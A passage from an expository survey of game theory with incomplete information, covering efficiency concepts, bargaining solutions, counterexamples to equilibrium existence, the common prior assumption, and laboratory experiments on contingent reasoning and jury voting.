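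Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) compared three stages at which one can judge welfare in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*. A decision rule specifies an outcome for every combination of types. It is ex ante efficient if no other feasible rule gives every player at least as high an expected payoff before types are known, and some player a higher one. It is interim efficient if no other feasible rule gives every type of every player at least as high an expected payoff, given what that type knows, and some type a higher one. It is ex post efficient if no other feasible rule gives every player at least as high a payoff at every combination of types, and some player a higher one at some combination.

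Every ex ante efficient rule is also interim efficient. If another rule helped some type and hurt none, that type's player would have a higher expected payoff, averaged over types, and nobody would have a lower one. For the same reason, every interim efficient rule is ex post efficient. The converses are false. Arrangement B is interim efficient, because a move towards A hurts the unlucky type, but it is not ex ante efficient.

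An example in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019) separates all three. A laptop manufacturer and a chip supplier bargain over their future profit. The supplier privately knows whether its chip will be old or new, and the manufacturer privately knows whether its other components will be old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Profit is $12 million with old components and either chip. With new components, it is $9 million if the chip is old and $15 million if it is new. Everyone can see which parts are used once production starts, so the contract can make payments depend on them. The manufacturer cares only about expected money, while the supplier is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its payment in millions of dollars.

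The simplest contract applies Nash's solution to each of the four cases separately, which always gives the supplier a third of the profit. It is ex post efficient because it wastes nothing in any case. But a supplier with an old chip will get either 4 or 3 million, depending on components it cannot see, and would rather have 3.5 million for certain. A supplier with a new chip would likewise rather have 4.5 million than a gamble between 4 and 5. A payment that depends only on the chip therefore makes both types of supplier better off, while the manufacturer's expected profit stays at 8 million, whatever its components. De Clippel and colleagues show that this kind of inefficiency is typical when a contract applies Nash's solution case by case.

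A fixed payment of 4 million also protects the supplier from the risk of having an old chip. The last column of the table gives the supplier's expected utility before it learns which chip it has.

| Contract | Payment for old chip | Payment for new chip | Efficient | Supplier's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of each profit | 4 or 3 | 4 or 5 | ex post | 1.992 |
| Payment by chip | 3.5 | 4.5 | ex post and interim | 1.996 |
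| Fixed payment | 4 | 4 | at all three stages | 2.000 |

A supplier that does not yet know which chip it will have prefers the fixed payment, but one that has a new chip ready prefers a payment that depends on the chip.

### When the rule depends on honest reports

Chips are easy to check, but a rule that depends on tastes or private costs has to rely on what people report. Holmstrom and Myerson therefore defined each kind of efficiency a second time, counting only rules under which honest reporting is an equilibrium, which makes six concepts in all. The stages nest as before, because the averaging argument works for any set of feasible rules. Even the best rule in the smaller set may look wasteful to an outsider. In the piano example, the linear equilibrium is the best that voluntary trade without a subsidy allows, but it still misses some worthwhile sales.

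Holmstrom and Myerson also found that everyone may vote against a rule that is incentive-efficient, meaning that no other rule with honest reporting can improve on it. This can happen when two partners choose among three projects. The first partner is cautious or ambitious, the second is secure or exposed to losses, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| Project | First partner, cautious | First partner, ambitious | Second partner, secure | Second partner, exposed |
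|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 0 | −8 |

Consider the rule that picks B if the second partner is exposed, and otherwise picks A for a cautious first partner and C for an ambitious one. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but a secure second partner is indifferent between expecting 1 from honesty and getting 1 by claiming to be exposed. Expected welfare is 5, the highest of any rule under which honest reporting is an equilibrium. Picking A whenever the first partner is cautious would raise expected welfare to 5.5 if both partners were honest, but a secure second partner would then expect 1.5 from claiming to be exposed, and would lie.

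Suppose the first partner, who is cautious, proposes to scrap the rule and simply choose A. The first partner gains, since A is worth 2 and the rule 1.5. An exposed second partner also gains, and a secure one loses nothing even after guessing why the first partner made the proposal, so both vote for A. But the rule then fails when the first partner makes no proposal, because the second partner can infer that the first is ambitious. A secure second partner then expects project C, which is worth 0 to them, and claims to be exposed in order to get B. The partners end up with A when the first is cautious and B when the first is ambitious, and expected welfare falls from 5 to 4.5.

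Holmstrom and Myerson called a rule durable if the players would never vote unanimously to replace it, whatever their types and whatever the alternative. De Clippel and colleagues note that durability and interim efficiency coincide when types become public, as in the laptop example. When types stay private, a rule that is optimal in the strategic form may survive only if the partners bind themselves to it before they know their types. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studied how private information limits what people can achieve by contract, depending on when they commit to a mechanism.

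### Bargaining after the players know their types

Harsanyi returned to the problem with Reinhard Selten in 1972, in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*. They modelled bargaining as a game and kept the payoffs of its "strict" equilibria, a class with special stability properties, together with random mixtures of these payoffs. From this set they selected the point that maximises a weighted version of Nash's product. If $x_i(t_i)$ is the expected gain of type $t_i$, the quantity to maximise is

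$$\prod_i \prod_{t_i} x_i(t_i)^{\,p_i(t_i)}.$$

Each type has its own factor, as in the semi-normal form, and the exponent is the type's probability.

Harsanyi and Selten derived the formula from axioms, which *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) sets out. Several are versions of Nash's own, such as the requirement that no other agreement be better for everybody. A new one requires that splitting a type in two leave the solution unchanged. Suppose we split the first person's debtor type in the hundred-dollar game by eye colour, which affects nothing. If every type counted equally, the debtor's gain would now enter the product twice, and the debtor's share would rise from 50 to about 67 dollars. With the probabilities as exponents, the two half-types together have the same weight as the original type, so the share stays at 50, the even split that Harsanyi's argument calls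 for.

For the laptop, it selects the fixed payment of 4 million. Nash's solution applied to the strategic form gives the supplier the same payment, since a contract signed before anybody knew their type would insure the supplier completely. It is odd that a supplier with a new chip should accept this, because the expected profit is then 13.5 million, against 10.5 million with an old chip, and the supplier is paid the same in both cases.

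Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, started from different axioms. One, probability invariance, reflects the fact that a type's probability and payoff scale affect decisions only through their product. Another says that removing alternatives should not change the solution if it remains available. The third says that if random dictatorship, in which a coin toss decides who dictates the agreement, is efficient, its outcome should be a solution. Myerson's solution also takes into account the players' temptation to lie about their types. That part drops out where types become public, and the solution for the laptop is payment by chip. Each side then expects the same fraction of the profit that its own type can expect to share in, a third for the supplier and two thirds for the manufacturer.

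De Clippel and colleagues analysed a game to see which solution bargaining would lead to. Both sides first propose a contract, then each decides privately whether to be conciliatory or to insist on its own terms. If both are conciliatory, each proposal is equally likely to become the agreement. If only one insists, its terms prevail, with some risk that the deal collapses. If both insist, the deal always collapses. The paper studies equilibria in which the two sides always agree, as the risk of collapse when only one side insists shrinks towards zero.

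Some sequence of these equilibria always approaches an interim efficient contract. Under mild conditions, which the laptop example meets, every interim efficient limit is a Myerson solution, which rules out the fixed payment. Other bargaining procedures led to the same result, including one in which the two sides take turns conceding and every delay is costly.

The result is strong for a field where almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, but it depends on contracts that can refer to the players' types. Such contracts let a bargainer offer terms that the other side would accept in every case, so a threat to assume the worst about the bargainer's type has little effect. Without verifiable types, the predictions are weaker. De Clippel and colleagues cite Kim (2017), in which every rule that is interim efficient under incentive constraints can arise in equilibrium when bargainers make take-it-or-leave-it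 offers in simple symmetric problems. They also cite Okada (2016), in which alternating offers lead to Nash's solution for each case separately. They attribute Okada's result to strong assumptions, including that offers do not respond to what a bargainer learns during the talks.

More recently, the economist Salamanca has proposed a solution for general Bayesian problems that builds on a conditional version of random dictatorship. A dictator in this theory has to balance the interests of their actual type against those of the other types that the other players think possible, because those players do not know the dictator's type. For example, if the chip supplier makes a demand that only the owner of a new chip would make, it reveals which chip it has.

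## Counterexamples with infinitely many types or without a common prior

Harsanyi's equivalence is about exact equilibria, and the welfare results that use it mostly assume finitely many types and a common prior. Some of these results fail without those conditions.

### Approximate equilibria

In an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies. Suppose one of a player's types has probability 0.01 and could gain 1 by changing its action, while the player's other types already play best responses. In the strategic form, the player can gain only 0.01 by switching strategies, so the profile may be a 0.01-equilibrium even though the rare type could gain 1 once it occurs.

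If $g_i(t_i)$ is the most that type $t_i$ could gain by deviating, the most the player could gain in the strategic form is the average $\sum_{t_i} p_i(t_i)\, g_i(t_i)$. If no type can gain more than $\varepsilon$, the average is also at most $\varepsilon$. But when the average is at most $\varepsilon$, a type with probability $p$ may still gain up to $\varepsilon/p$. The two conditions coincide only at $\varepsilon = 0$. Game theorists call a profile that meets the condition on the average a Harsanyi $\varepsilon$-equilibrium and one that meets the condition on each type a Bayesian $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. They are called here the ex ante and the interim $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

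The type-agent form gives a third answer if it weights each type's payoff by its probability. If a player has ten equally likely types and each could gain 0.1 by deviating, the player's gain is 0.1 in the strategic form, but each agent's gain is only 0.01 in the type-agent form.

Bounds on the worst equilibrium need only the ex ante version. If the strategic form is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth and each of $n$ players could gain at most $\varepsilon$, the usual proof gives

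$$W(s) \ \ge\ \frac{\lambda\, W(s^*) - n\varepsilon}{1 + \mu}.$$

Expected welfare gives a rare type little weight, so its mistake barely weakens the bound.

### Existence with infinitely many types

A bidder's value or a firm's cost can often be any number in an interval. A strategy is then a function on infinitely many types, and it has to be measurable, which means roughly that the probabilities and averages it involves are well defined. Hellman (2012), in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, requires measurability because nobody can explicitly construct a non-measurable strategy and because such a strategy has no expected payoff.

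Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber proved the standard existence theorem in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985). It allows players to randomise, and it assumes that payoffs vary continuously with actions and that the game satisfies "absolute continuity of information". The latter means that any event with probability zero when each player's type is drawn independently from that player's marginal distribution also has probability zero under the prior.

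The condition holds for independent types and for types with a joint density, however strongly they are correlated. It always holds for finitely or countably many types. But it fails if two players see the same random number between 0 and 1, because their types always coincide, which independent draws would almost never do.

### A game without a measurable equilibrium

Simon's *Games of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, and the Measurability of Equilibria* (2003) gave the first example of a Bayesian game without a measurable equilibrium. Hellman later gave an example with two players instead of Simon's three, and its type-agent form shows clearly why no measurable equilibrium exists.

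Each type belongs to a generation 1, 2, 3, ... and has a record of infinitely many fair coin tosses. Its successor is the type in the next generation with the same record minus the first toss. Odd generations are types of one player, and even generations are types of the other. Each type raises or lowers a flag and receives a payoff that depends on its successor's flag.

| First toss in the record | Payoff from raising | Payoff from lowering |
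|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 if the successor raises, otherwise 0 | 0.3 |
| Tails | 0.7 | 1 if the successor raises, otherwise 0 |

From the second generation on, a type considers three states equally likely and receives these payoffs in only one of them. This divides its incentives by three but does not change its best action.

If the successor's action is certain, a type with heads does best to copy it and a type with tails does best to do the opposite. If the successor raises with probability $q$, a type with heads is indifferent only at $q = 0.3$ and a type with tails only at $q = 0.7$. Two types whose records differ only in the first toss have the same successor, so at most one of them can randomise in equilibrium, and neither does if the successor doesn't. The share of types that randomise in each generation is therefore at most half the share in the next. It is at most $2^{-n}$ times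 the share $n$ generations on, for every $n$, so it must be zero.

Except on a set of types with probability zero, every type therefore copies or reverses its successor's flag. A type's flag matches the flag of the type $k$ generations later if the first $k$ tosses contain an even number of tails, and differs from it otherwise. That later type's record begins after toss $k$, and half the types in every generation raise their flags, because heads and tails are equally likely. So someone who has read the first $k$ tosses of a record still assigns probability $1/2$ to the flag being up, however large $k$ is.

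No measurable strategy can behave in this way. Paul Lévy proved that if a measurable rule assigns a definite action to each infinite record, then the probability of a given action, conditional on the first n entries of the record, tends to 0 or 1 as n grows. The game therefore has no measurable equilibrium.

The game does have non-measurable equilibria. One type's flag determines the flags of all the types connected to it through successors, so we could pick one type from each connected group, let it raise its flag, and work out the rest. No type could then gain by switching. But there are uncountably many groups and no measurable rule for picking one type from each, so the equilibrium's expected payoffs, and hence its welfare, are undefined.

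Simon's example also uses infinite records and extends them in both directions. *Locally Finite Knowledge Structures* (2011) attributes the example's lack of a measurable equilibrium to the operation that shifts a record by one place. The published version of Hellman's paper, *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria* (2014), adds a game with no equilibrium, not even a non-measurable one.

### When approximate equilibria exist

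For $\varepsilon$ below 1/100, Hellman's game has no measurable interim $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, but it has ex ante ones for every positive $\varepsilon$. The players' beliefs fit a common prior under which each generation is half as likely as the one before. If all types from generation 7 onwards raise their flags and earlier types play best replies, the only types that make a mistake are those from generation 7 onwards whose first toss is tails. The players lose about 0.002 in total on average from these mistakes, because they matter in less than 1% of plays. But each type that makes one would gain 0.1 in expectation by lowering its flag.

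Simon and Tomkowicz (2017), in *A Bayesian Game without epsilon equilibria*, compare the rare types that make mistakes to a firewall that absorbs the problems measurability causes. They construct a three-player game in which no firewall is possible, so the game has no ex ante $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/1000. Each type's choice depends on the actions of two other types instead of one. In equilibrium, with the actions labelled 0 and 1, a type adds those two actions to a random digit of its own and plays 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. These dependencies form a branching structure, and any finite piece of it has about as many types at its edge as inside, so the types that make mistakes cannot be rare.

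The table shows which kinds of measurable equilibrium the three examples have.

| Game | Players | Exact | Interim $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$ | Ex ante $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for every $\varepsilon > 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Hellman | 2 | no | no | yes |
| Simon and Tomkowicz | 3 | no | no | no |

The interim entry for the first game is based on a private communication from Simon to Hellman. *On games without approximate equilibria* (Levy 2020) confirms the last column.

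Some economists have hoped to restore equilibria with a looser notion of probability, which need only add up over finitely many events. In *A measure theoretic paradox from a continuous colouring rule*, Simon and Tomkowicz (2022) describe the belief that this works as widely held. They refute it with a rule for colouring points that no colouring measurable in even this looser sense can satisfy. According to *A Continuous Paradoxical Colouring Rule Using Group Action* (2021), there is a Bayesian game without approximate equilibria of this looser kind.

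*Equilibria existence in Bayesian games* (Hellman and Levy, 2021) studies when equilibria exist in games where each type considers only countably many states possible. If a measurable rule can pick one state from each connected group of states, equilibria exist and the ex ante and interim versions agree. If no such rule exists, the game has no interim $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for some payoffs. But if the groups are limits of growing finite clusters, as in Hellman's example, an ex ante $\varepsilon$-equilibrium exists for every positive $\varepsilon$.

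Jacobovic and Solan (2024), in *Bayesian games with nested information*, proved that equilibria exist in games whose players can be ranked so that each knows everything the lower-ranked players know. Their introduction describes the earlier counterexamples correctly, but a later passage swaps them and says that the games of Simon and Hellman lack ex ante $\varepsilon$-equilibria.

The proof replaces the game with a finite one. It rounds the best-informed player's beliefs about the payoffs to one of finitely many values, then does the same for the next player's beliefs about the payoffs and the first player's rounded beliefs, and so on down to the least-informed player. The procedure ends because, with nested information, the hierarchy of beliefs has only as many levels as there are players. The rounded game has finitely many types and therefore an equilibrium, which is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium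 of the original game if the rounding is fine enough.

If there are finitely many actions and possible payoffs, no type can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. For more general actions and payoffs, the theorem guarantees only an ex ante $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. Jacobovic and Solan leave open whether an exact equilibrium always exists. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the strategies may approach a profile in which the players' actions are correlated, as if a mediator had coordinated them.

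### A game with equilibria but no best one

The proof that every finite Bayesian game has a best equilibrium also works with infinitely many types under the conditions of Milgrom and Weber. Without absolute continuity there may be no best equilibrium, even for a team.

Two people each see a record of infinitely many fair coin tosses. With probability 1/2 the records are identical. Otherwise they agree for the first $N$ tosses and are independent from then on, where $N$ is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each person raises or lowers a flag. Both get 1 if the flags match and the records are identical, or if the flags differ and the records differ. Otherwise both get 0.

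Suppose both raise the flag exactly when toss $n$ is heads. They always win with identical records. With different records, toss $n$ agrees for certain if $N \ge n$, which has probability $2^{-n}$, and otherwise half of the time. They therefore win with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1 - 2^{-n}}{2} = \frac{3}{4} - \frac{2^{-n}}{4}.$$

This is an equilibrium for every $n$, because a person who did the opposite would win with probability only $1/4 + 2^{-n}/4$. Its welfare is 0.625 for $n = 1$, 0.6875 for $n = 2$ and 0.7498 for $n = 10$.

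No pair of strategies reaches 3/4. Let $f$ be 1 if the first person raises the flag and −1 if not, or the average of the two if that person randomises, and define $g$ in the same way for the second person. Write $f_0$ for the average of $f$ and $f_k$ for the change in its expected value when somebody reading the record comes to toss $k$. The probability of winning is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k \ge 0} \left(1 - 2^{-k}\right) \mathbb{E}[f_k\, g_k].$$

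The absolute values of the expectations $\mathbb{E}[f_k\, g_k]$ add up to at most 1. Every factor $1 - 2^{-k}$ is below 1, so the whole expression is below 3/4. For every equilibrium there is a better one, so there is no best equilibrium, and there is no best strategy profile either.

The reason is that the payoffs are discontinuous. If only one person follows toss $n$, the payoffs approach those of a coin toss as $n$ grows. If both do, their flags still match whenever their records are identical, whereas two separate coins would match only half the time. Levy calls such payoffs separately continuous, meaning that they vary continuously with each player's strategy while the others stay fixed, but not necessarily when several strategies change together.

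A mediator could produce the limit by asking for the records, then giving both people the same random recommendation if the records are identical and independent ones if not. This agrees with a general result of Carbonell-Nicolau (2021) that when finite games approximate an infinite one with continuous payoffs, the limits of their equilibria are communication equilibria, but not always Bayes–Nash equilibria.

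The price of stability still makes sense in this game if we define it using the least upper bound of equilibrium welfare, here 3/4. If a game has no exact equilibrium but has ex ante $\varepsilon$-equilibria for every positive $\varepsilon$, we can use the limits of their welfare as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Even this is impossible in the game of Simon and Tomkowicz, which they describe as one that "has equilibria, but no equilibrium payoff".

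### Harsanyi's consistency requirement

In the third part of his paper, Harsanyi called the players' beliefs consistent if they all follow from one common prior. For two players with two types each, this comes down to a single equation. The prior probabilities of the four combinations must satisfy

$$\frac{p_{LL}}{p_{LH}} \cdot \frac{p_{LH}}{p_{HH}} \cdot \frac{p_{HH}}{p_{HL}} \cdot \frac{p_{HL}}{p_{LL}} = 1,$$

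and each ratio is the odds that one type assigns to the other player's types. In the earlier example without a common prior, a firm that thought its rival four times as likely to have the same costs as different ones faced a rival that thought the two equally likely. The odds multiply to 4 × 1 × 4 × 1 = 16.

Most sets of beliefs are inconsistent in this sense. If two players have ten types each, specifying their beliefs takes 180 free parameters, while specifying a common prior takes only 99.

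Robert Aumann later gave the name "Harsanyi doctrine" to the view behind the common prior, that people's beliefs should differ only if their information does. Economists rely on it for results such as the theorem that differences in information alone do not lead people to trade.

Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that nothing in the theory of rational choice requires a common prior. The theory specifies how people should revise their beliefs but lets them start from different ones, just as it lets them have different tastes. Morris also rejected the worry that models with different priors could be made to fit any outcome, and noted that a common prior rules out the natural answer to some questions, such as why people speculate.

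Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul (1997), and Gul (1998) in a comment on Aumann's work, questioned whether the common prior assumption is meaningful. The lottery over types is usually only a modelling device, so it is unclear what it would mean for the players to have agreed on its probabilities before it took place, or why they should have.

Aumann replied in 1998 that one can state the assumption entirely in terms of present beliefs. With finitely many types, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet from which every type of every player expects to gain. In the example of the two firms, suppose that firm 2 pays firm 1 one dollar if their costs are the same, and firm 1 pays firm 2 two dollars if they differ. Every type of firm 1 believes the costs are the same with probability 0.8 and expects to gain 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.40 dollars. Every type of firm 2 believes this with probability 0.5 and expects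 to gain 1 − 0.5 = 0.50 dollars. Under a common prior, the firms' average gains would have to add up to zero.

The reply explains what the assumption means but does not show that real people satisfy it. The link between beliefs and bets also does not carry over completely to infinitely many types. Hellman and Levy describe games with a common prior in which the players could never agree on a bet before learning their types, but would always find an acceptable one afterwards.

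### Equilibria without a common prior

With finitely many types and actions, an equilibrium exists even without a common prior, because Nash's theorem still applies to the type-agent form.

*Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2026) handles infinitely many types by replacing the game with a surrogate that has a common prior. Types are independent under this prior, and the paper adjusts the payoffs to compensate. For the two firms, we can make all four combinations of costs equally likely. The costs are then the same with probability 0.5, but firm 1 believes this probability is 0.8, so we multiply its payoffs by 1.6 when the costs are the same and by 0.4 when they differ. Each type's expected payoff from each action is unchanged, so the equilibria are the same.

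The method requires a single distribution with independent types such that any event with zero probability under it also has zero probability under the beliefs of every type of every player. This condition extends that of Milgrom and Weber and, like theirs, fails when two players see the same continuous signal. But it allows players' beliefs to disagree strongly. Suppose each player believes that the other's type is normally distributed around a fixed fraction of their own, but the two assume different variances. Kojevnikov and Song show that no common prior fits these beliefs, yet their condition holds.

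Their theorem states that an equilibrium exists if and only if the surrogate game has a Nash equilibrium for some distribution of this kind. The equilibrium condition must hold for every type, because there is no common prior that would determine which types can be ignored. They also cite a result by Amanda Friedenberg and Martin Meier, who used Hellman's example to construct a game with finitely many actions that has no equilibrium when the type space includes every possible hierarchy of beliefs.

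The surrogate game can't be used to measure welfare, because its prior is arbitrary. For example, the two firms' bet only moves money between them, but in the surrogate game it has an expected total value of 0.90 dollars.

### Welfare when beliefs differ

Suppose Ana thinks a coin will land heads with probability 0.9, and Ben thinks the probability is 0.1. They bet one dollar at even odds, Ana on heads and Ben on tails. Each expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 dollars, so together they expect 1.60 dollars. But one of them always gains a dollar and the other loses one, so the expected total is zero under any single belief about the coin.

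The theorem that a team's best profile is an equilibrium also fails when the players disagree. Suppose Ana and Ben each raise or lower a flag before the coin lands. Both get 1 if the flags match and the coin shows heads, or if the flags differ and it shows tails. Otherwise both get 0. Ana thinks matching flags would win 90% of the time, while Ben thinks they would win 10% of the time. So Ana wants the flags to match and Ben wants them to differ, even though their payoffs are always identical. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities, which wins half of the time.

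The smoothness proofs for the worst equilibrium have a similar problem, because the players' expected payoffs from deviating no longer add up to a single expected value.

In 2014, Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong proposed a welfare criterion that does not favor any one player's beliefs. They call a belief reasonable if it is a weighted average of the players' beliefs, and call one outcome better than another only if the first has higher expected welfare under every reasonable belief. For Ana and Ben, the reasonable beliefs are those that give heads a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

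The criterion ranks betting and not betting equally if utility is linear in money, but ranks betting lower if people are risk-averse. Suppose that each person has one dollar and that utility is the square root of wealth. Without the bet, their utilities add up to 2. With it, one ends up with two dollars and the other with nothing, so their utilities add up to about 1.41 whichever way the coin lands. Both still want to bet, since each expects a utility of 0.9 × 1.41, or about 1.27.

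In the flag game, the criterion cannot rank the profiles because which one is better depends on the belief. If $h$ is the probability of heads, raising both flags wins with probability $h$, and raising only one wins with probability $1 - h$. The equilibrium wins half of the time under every belief, and somebody who knew how the coin would land could always win. The price of stability is therefore 1/2 whoever is right about the coin, whereas the strategy representability gap can be anything from 1/2 to 0.9.

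Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler, also in 2014, instead restricted the usual argument that a trade is good if everybody involved wants it. They also require that everybody would gain under some single belief, which need not be anyone's own. The bet fails this condition because Ana gains only if heads is more likely than tails, and Ben only if it is less likely.

Suppose Ana owns a machine that may or may not work. She gives it a 30% chance and Ben gives it 80%. A working machine is worth 60 dollars to Ana and 100 to Ben, and a broken one is worth nothing. If Ben buys it for 50 dollars, both expect to gain, and both would still expect to gain if they agreed on a 70% chance. The sale passes the test because Ben can make better use of the machine.

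If a working machine were worth 100 dollars to Ana too, both would still want the sale, but no shared belief could justify it. Ana would gain only if the chance that the machine works were below 50%, and Ben only if it were above. The sale would then be a bet on whether the machine works. Gilboa and his colleagues conclude that the fact that both people want such a bet is not enough to show that it is good, but they do not conclude that it is bad. The criterion of Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong can reject a bet that everyone wants, but using it requires a way to add up different people's utilities.

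## Experiments with people and with learning algorithms

The theorems assume players who calculate without error. Experimenters have studied whether people who plan for every type choose the same actions as they would after learning their type, and whether groups of people with common interests reach the best equilibrium. Computer scientists have studied the second question with learning algorithms.

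### Planning for every type

In 1967 Reinhard Selten proposed that participants in experiments should write complete strategies. They first played the game in the usual way until they understood it, then wrote a plan covering every situation, discussed it with the experimenters and revised it. Most experimenters now use a shorter version, the strategy method, in which participants state a choice for every situation that might arise and the experimenter carries out the one that applies. Under the direct-response method, participants learn their situation before they choose. If the situations are types, participants play Harsanyi's strategic form under the strategy method and the Bayesian game at the interim stage under direct response.

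The strategy method also yields more data. In one experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, only five of 66 first movers passed the decision on to their partner. The strategy method produced 66 decisions by partners, while direct response would have produced five.

*The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) surveys 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results. People punish less when they have to decide in advance. In Brandts and Charness's own earlier experiment, 56% of participants punished a partner who had deceived them and then acted against their interests when they responded directly, but only 28% did so when they decided in advance. All four studies that found a clear difference asked for at most two contingent choices, and three of them had participants play only once.

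In most of these experiments, participants make plans for what another person might do. Harsanyi's plans cover what the player might privately know, and four of the comparisons come close to that. Rapoport and Fuller had buyers and sellers play the price-naming game from the piano example for 25 rounds, with values and costs drawn between 0 and 100. Each participant then listed a price for each of 25 possible values. The listed prices correlated strongly with the prices the same person had named in play, and they broke the rule that a higher value calls for a higher price less often than the played prices did. Armentier and Treich asked bidders in a first-price auction for a bid at each of five possible values. The bids did not differ significantly from those in an earlier experiment in which bidders knew their value.

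In a third experiment, each of three people had a 2/3 chance of winning some money and decided how much to give to any losers. Those who decided before the draw gave about as much as those who knew they had won. In the fourth, participants chose whether to insure their money at each of seven possible levels of wealth. They could change their choice after learning the actual level, and only two of 63 did.

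These results suggest that the plans people make for each of their possible types mostly match what they would do once they knew their type, but the evidence has gaps. A comparison with few participants can easily miss a real difference. The auction study relied on data from a different experiment, and Brandts and Charness point out that the people who kept their insurance choices may have done so because they dislike changing their minds.

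Different results from the two methods would not refute Harsanyi's theorem either. Chen and Schonger argue in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II* that the methods are equivalent for the money payoffs, but participants' utilities may also depend on other things. Suppose that someone feels ashamed of having planned to keep all their winnings, even if they then lose the draw. The utility of the type that loses now depends on the action planned for the type that wins, whereas the proof of equivalence needs a separate term for each type. An experimenter who observes a difference therefore cannot tell from that alone whether people made mistakes or cared about more than the money.

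Planning also affects beliefs. Under Bayes' rule, a person's belief given a signal is the same whether they work it out before or after seeing the signal. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, found that people treat a signal as less informative while it is still hypothetical. Where types are correlated, a planner with this bias would underestimate how much a player's type reveals about the other players' types.

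### Reasoning about what others know

A player who has learned their own type still has to reason about cases. A juror who has formed an impression, for example, has to ask what they could infer from the others' votes if their own vote decided the outcome. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa 2012, published in 2014) isolates this step in an experiment.

A computer draws a ball from a jar of ten red and blue balls. The participant and two computer voters vote on its color, and the participant earns $2 if the majority is right. The computer voters see the ball, and both vote red if it is red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a known probability $q$. The participant knows this rule and the contents of the jar, but sees neither the ball nor the computers' votes.

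The participant should always vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls are red. When the ball is red, the computers' votes already determine the outcome, so the participant's vote matters only when the ball is blue and the computers disagree. With six red balls and $q = 0.9$, for example, the participant wins 99.6% of the time by voting blue and 92.4% by voting red.

After many rounds without feedback, 79% of participants still failed to vote this way, and 50% failed even with detailed feedback. When Esponda and Vespa let new participants see the computers' votes before voting, only 22% failed to conclude from a split vote that the ball was blue. But 79% of those who succeeded got it wrong when they moved to the original version, where they had to draw the same inference from votes they could only imagine.

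A further version removed the link between the computers' votes and the ball. The participant won if at least one of the three votes matched the ball, and the two computers never both voted blue. The participant's vote therefore mattered only when both computers had voted red and the ball was blue. Voting blue was again best, but 65% of participants did not do so.

Because the computers follow a published rule, a mistaken guess about the others' behavior cannot explain a participant's wrong vote. The rule also makes the experiment a decision problem for one person, so it cannot show which equilibrium a group would reach. The wrong votes are not evidence against Harsanyi's equivalence, because someone who plans for every type has to make the same inference as someone who knows their type. These errors still matter for welfare, because every result about equilibria assumes best replies. The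 bounds on the worst equilibrium weaken only in proportion to what players could gain by deviating. That gain is 7.2 percentage points in the example with $q = 0.9$, worth about 14 cents a round, and 20 points if $q = 0.5$.

Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, asked whether people struggle because they have several cases to consider or because they do not know which case is real. Participants named a price for a firm that was equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner, and was worth 50% more to the buyer. The sale went through if the price covered the owner's value. A price of 20 buys only the low-value firm, for a profit of 10. A price of 120 buys either firm, with a loss of 90 on the low-value firm and a profit of 60 on the high-value one. Few people should want that gamble, so the best price is 20.

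A second group faced two firms, one of each value, and named a single price that applied to both, so they had the same cases to consider but no uncertainty. Both groups later faced values so close together that the higher price was best whatever a participant's attitude to risk. Participants counted as successful if they named the best price consistently in both parts.

| What the participant faced | Successful |
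|---|---|
| One firm of uncertain value | 19.7% |
| Two firms of known values, one price for both | 41.5% |
| One firm of known value | 62.6% |

About half of the gap between the first and last rows thus comes from uncertainty itself. The difference remained after Martínez-Marquina and colleagues controlled for participants' choices between lotteries with the same payoffs, so a taste for gambling does not explain it. When asked to advise a newcomer, 52.5% of participants with two certain firms mentioned all four combinations of price and value, compared with 26.6% of those with one uncertain firm.

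Each cell of Harsanyi's table contains a payoff already averaged over types, so it resembles the version with two certain firms. Averaging in advance makes no difference to a player who maximizes expected payoffs, but it doubled these participants' rate of success. People might therefore play better from a finished table of averages than from the Bayesian game it represents. The experiment does not test this directly, because no participant faced another player.

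The way a problem directs attention may also matter. In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa report that classic mistakes, including overbidding in auctions, arise largely because people choose differently when a problem is presented in the usual way than when the presentation focuses on the cases in which their action makes a difference.

### Juries in the laboratory

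A jury whose members all want the right verdict is a team, so its best strategy profile is an equilibrium. If the jurors are interchangeable, the best symmetric profile is also an equilibrium, by McLennan's theorem. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, examined whether people behave this way. They formed groups of three and six, gave each member a private signal that was right with probability 0.7, and had the groups decide by majority or by unanimity. Each member earned more if the group's decision was correct.

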